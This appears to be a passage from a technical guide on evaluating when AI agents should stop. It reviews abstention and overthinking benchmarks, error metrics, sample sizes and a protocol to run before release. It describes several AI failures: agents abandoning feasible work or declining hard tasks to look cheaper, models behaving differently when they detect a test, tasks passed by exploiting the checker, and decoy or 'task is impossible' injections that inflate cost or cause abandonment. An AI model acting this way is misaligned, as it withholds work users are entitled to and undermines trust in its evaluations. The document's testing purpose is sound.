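A tester can check whether an agent recognizes infeasible tasks by using matched pairs like those suggested earlier for training. Each pair contains a feasible task and a copy made infeasible by removing one tool or number, or by adding one contradiction. The agent should finish the original and stop on the altered version.

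To test for overthinking attacks, the tester gives the agent the same task with and without a planted decoy. The agent should finish both versions using about the same amount of compute. A decoy also adds text to read, so a third version with harmless text of the same length helps to separate the compute used for reading from the compute used for solving the decoy. A fourth version should contain file instructions that the task needs, as in the training mix.

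*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one version but not in the other, because of a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

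Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% and GPT-5.5 got 52.5%. The top two made different mistakes. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and correctly declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. The models handled missing tools best and conflicting evidence worst. When the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool reply had revealed it.

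*AgentAbstain* scores an agent's decision but not the compute used to reach it, so an agent that declines after an hour of tool calls gets the same score as one that declines at once. Opus failed 23.5% of the feasible tasks, but some of those failures may have been mistakes rather than wrong decisions to decline, so its false-abort rate on those tasks is at most 23.5%.

### What other tests label and miss

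*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models would stop and decline when a question has no proper answer. Its 889 questions take two to five steps to work through, and each has a false premise, asks for a fact nobody knows, or omits something necessary. Each model could search up to eight times and had to decline for the right reason. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, did so on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so these scores may not reflect normal use.

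GPT-5.4 used up its searches without answering on only 0.1% of questions, but it answered 72.7% as if nothing were wrong with them. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1% that way, but ran out of searches on 54.8%. A test that measured only compute use would favor GPT-5.4.

The researchers also found the first point in each run where the model had enough evidence to decline, and counted the tokens it generated afterwards. Model averages ranged from 704 to 10,321 tokens. These averages exclude runs that used up all eight searches, so they probably understate the waste. Because every question is unanswerable, the test can't detect a model that declines too readily.

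Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. They made unanswerable versions of three sets of mathematics and science questions by deleting the context before the final question. They also compared two models before and after reasoning training, which lowered abstention by an average of 24%. Giving one of these models more reasoning tokens, from 512 up to 4,096, improved its accuracy, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable questions, and sometimes less often. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered without using tools.

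Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, scored overthinking and underthinking together. On easy questions, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct answer that uses *k* reasoning tokens earns about

1 − *k*/1,000,

or nothing if *k* is 1,000 or more. On hard problems, only accuracy counts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which stays close to the lower one. The best of 33 models was OpenAI's o3, at 71.1%. Many reasoning models used more than 1,300 tokens on questions as simple as converting one meter to centimeters. Every question has an answer, so the test can't show whether a model would give up on an impossible one.

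| Test | Tasks | Tools | Counts tokens | Planted decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | Feasible and infeasible, in pairs | Yes | No | No |
| *HopRefusalBench* | Unanswerable only | Search | Yes | No |
| *AbstentionBench* | Answerable and unanswerable, some in pairs | No | Only in a side experiment | No |
| *OptimalThinkingBench* | Answerable only, easy and hard | No | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feasible, and the same with tools removed | Yes | Yes | No |

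A developer would have to combine several of these tests and add the attacks. The newest models tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the results don't show how well the current flagship models stop.

### What to measure

The false-continue rate described earlier covers one error. For the other, the tester needs a false-abort rate for whole runs rather than for single predictions:

false-abort rate = (stopped runs that would have succeeded) / (all runs that would have succeeded).

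To find out whether a stopped run would have succeeded, a tester using a simulated environment can save the state when the agent stops, then make the agent continue from there. Stopping isn't a false abort if the agent could never have finished the task, even if the task was feasible. For infeasible tasks, the tester should also record how many tokens the agent used before stopping, since stopping after a million tokens is barely better than not stopping.

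The tester should report both the median and the tail of the amplification factor. If a decoy multiplies the cost by 1.1 in 95 of 100 runs and by 100 in the other five, the median of 1.1 looks harmless, but the 99th percentile is 100. The tester should also report the cost in dollars, because a small baseline inflates the ratio, as it did in OverThink's 46-fold result.

Some of the tail is due to chance, because two runs of the same task can use very different amounts of compute even without an attack. Running the unaltered task twice shows how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise.

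*Cost per solved task* is total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved. It's a useful measure of waste, but making it a target is dangerous because an agent can lower it by declining hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90 easy tasks at $1 each and 10 hard ones at $50 each, for an average of $5.90. If it declines the hard ones at no cost, the average falls to $1.

The most informative result is a curve showing the share of runs that succeed within each token budget. If the agent doesn't know its budget, one set of runs without a cap is enough to draw the whole curve. An agent that can see its budget may work differently at each level, so it needs separate runs for each. In Bouke's audit, 90 of 102 evaluations don't specify whether the agent knew its budget.

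### Why averages hide lost long tasks

Suppose 2% of tasks need very long runs, and the agent normally solves half of those. A bound that makes all the long tasks fail lowers the overall success rate by only one percentage point. The developer might accept that loss without noticing that the agent can no longer complete any of them.

Even a score designed to balance the two errors can rise while accuracy on hard questions falls. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with the L1 length targets described earlier. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points on easy questions and by 13.1 points on hard ones, from 47.7% to 34.6%. Its combined score still rose from 24.3 to 28.5, because shorter reasoning on easy questions outweighed the loss.

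Evaluators should therefore report results separately for short, medium and long tasks, grouped by how much work each task needs. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by the fewest output tokens in any successful run. This measure ranked a genuinely hard task above a tractable one about 75% of the time, so it is a reasonable way to group tasks but not an exact measure of difficulty. Extra attempts can lower the minimum but never raise it, so each task should get the same number of attempts.

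The runs that determine the groups should also be separate from those that test the bound. Otherwise, some tasks will end up in the long group only because their run without the bound happened to be long, and the bound will look more harmful than it is.

### How many runs it takes

Showing that a bound does little harm takes more runs than most people would expect. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and the developer will accept a loss of up to two percentage points. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of approving a bound that really costs two points, and an 80% chance of approving one that costs nothing. With separate sets of runs with and without the bound, each set needs

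*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

runs, where *p* is the success rate and *d* is the acceptable loss. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is about 7,700. Accepting a loss of up to five points reduces it to about 1,240.

Running the same tasks with and without the bound usually requires fewer runs, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, both provide ways to calculate the sample size for such comparisons. If *D* is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails, the number of pairs is approximately

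*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *D*/*d*².

| Share of pairs that disagree | Pairs needed, 2-point loss | Pairs needed, 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,730 | 1,240 |
| 20% | 3,090 | 495 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 250 |

Each pair takes two runs. In the first row, the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, so pairing saves no runs. Pairing helps most when the agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others.

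Long tasks are scarce, so a tester may have to run each one several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, on one mathematics test, random variation in the models' answers typically contributed more than twice as much error as the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from random variation. But ten runs of one task aren't equivalent to ten independent tasks, so *evalci* resamples whole groups of related runs.

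A plain cap that the agent can't see takes much less effort to test. Any run that finishes below the cap would be the same without it, so the tester can record uncapped runs and count the successes that came after the cap. If there are none in 149 runs, the loss is below two percentage points with 95% confidence. This shortcut doesn't work for trained stopping or a visible budget, because either can change the run from the beginning. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs to estimate the effect of early stopping, but left it to future research to test agents that make these predictions while they work.

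### How a test can mislead

Some tasks labeled infeasible can be done. Cheng and colleagues note that removing a tool doesn't guarantee a task is infeasible, because the agent may find or build another. One model in their study declined a task because it had no tool for generating a random identifier, but an agent with a command line could generate one easily. Labels that were correct for last year's agents may now be wrong, so testers should retry these tasks with each new model and read through any apparent successes.

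As with the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, a record of failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 125 tasks that no agent had honestly solved in Terminal-Bench 3, a set of difficult command-line tasks. They could certify only 78 as working tasks that remained unsolved. Of the rest, 14 had reference solutions that failed, 8 suffered mainly from infrastructure failures, 4 could be passed only by exploiting the checker, and 21 lacked enough evidence. Only 25 of the 78 had reference solutions that had passed at least twice.

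Models may also detect that they are being tested. A payment task that obviously lacks a payment tool looks like a test, so an agent might decline it but keep retrying when a real payment service fails. Wrong guesses about a test can also lengthen runs, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Testers can reduce the problem by building tasks from real logs and giving the agent the same instructions it gets in the product.

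A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once a developer has tuned a defense against it. Test attackers should know the finished system's limits and get repeated attempts against it. They should try separately to run up the largest bill and to make the agent abandon the most tasks. A planted message that a task is impossible uses almost no tokens and won't trigger a spending alert. A test that counted only tokens would also have missed the tasks that Bounded Autonomy's defense lost under attack.

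The test can be expensive. In the Terminal-Bench 3 records, about 25,900 agent runs cost $105,933, or about $4 each. At that price, the unpaired two-point test above would cost about $63,000, and a paired one with 10% disagreement would cost about $13,000. Long tasks cost more. If each run costs $50, 250 pairs cost $25,000. Using 50 pairs reduces the cost to $5,000 but can only rule out losses above about 11 points.

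The test may also use too few runs if the software underestimates the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the true error, the test needs four times as many runs as calculated.

### A protocol before release

The numbers here are for a developer who will accept a loss of two points overall and five points on long tasks, and whose pairs disagree 10% of the time. A small trial should check the 10% rate first.

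1. **Set the pass marks.** Before any runs, write down the acceptable losses, the highest acceptable false-continue rate, and the most that an attacked run may cost at the 99th percentile. Put a hard spending cap on the whole test.

2. **Collect feasible tasks.** Gather about 1,550, with at least 250 in the long group. Each needs a reference solution that passes twice, and an empty submission must fail. Use a separate batch of runs to sort the tasks by length. If the long group contains a larger share of the test than of real work, weight the overall result to match real use.

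3. **Make the altered versions.** Create 400 infeasible versions by removing a tool or adding a contradiction, and have two people check a sample. That is enough to measure the false-continue rate to within about five points. For another few hundred tasks, make versions with a decoy, with harmless text of the same length, and with file instructions that the agent must follow.

4. **Check that the agent can stop.** Bouke describes a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task with a command that didn't work because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. Log solved tasks, wrong answers, honest stops, requests for help, exhausted budgets and infrastructure failures separately.

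5. **Measure the noise, then the bound.** Run the old system twice on a sample of unaltered tasks. Then run the old and new systems on every feasible task, and the new system on the infeasible ones. If the only change is a hidden cap, replay the old system's recorded runs instead.

6. **Attack the finished system.** Run the decoy versions first. Then give the test attackers a fixed number of attempts and full knowledge of the limits. Record the bill and the completed tasks for each attempt.

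7. **Decide by group.** Approve the bound only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for lost success is within the limit, both overall and for long tasks. If only the long group fails, use the bound for shorter work and give long tasks a larger budget.

8. **Keep checking after release.** With users' permission, let a random 1% of stopped runs continue at the developer's expense, within the same permissions and under a separate cap. The share that succeed shows how often the agent is giving up on work it could have finished.
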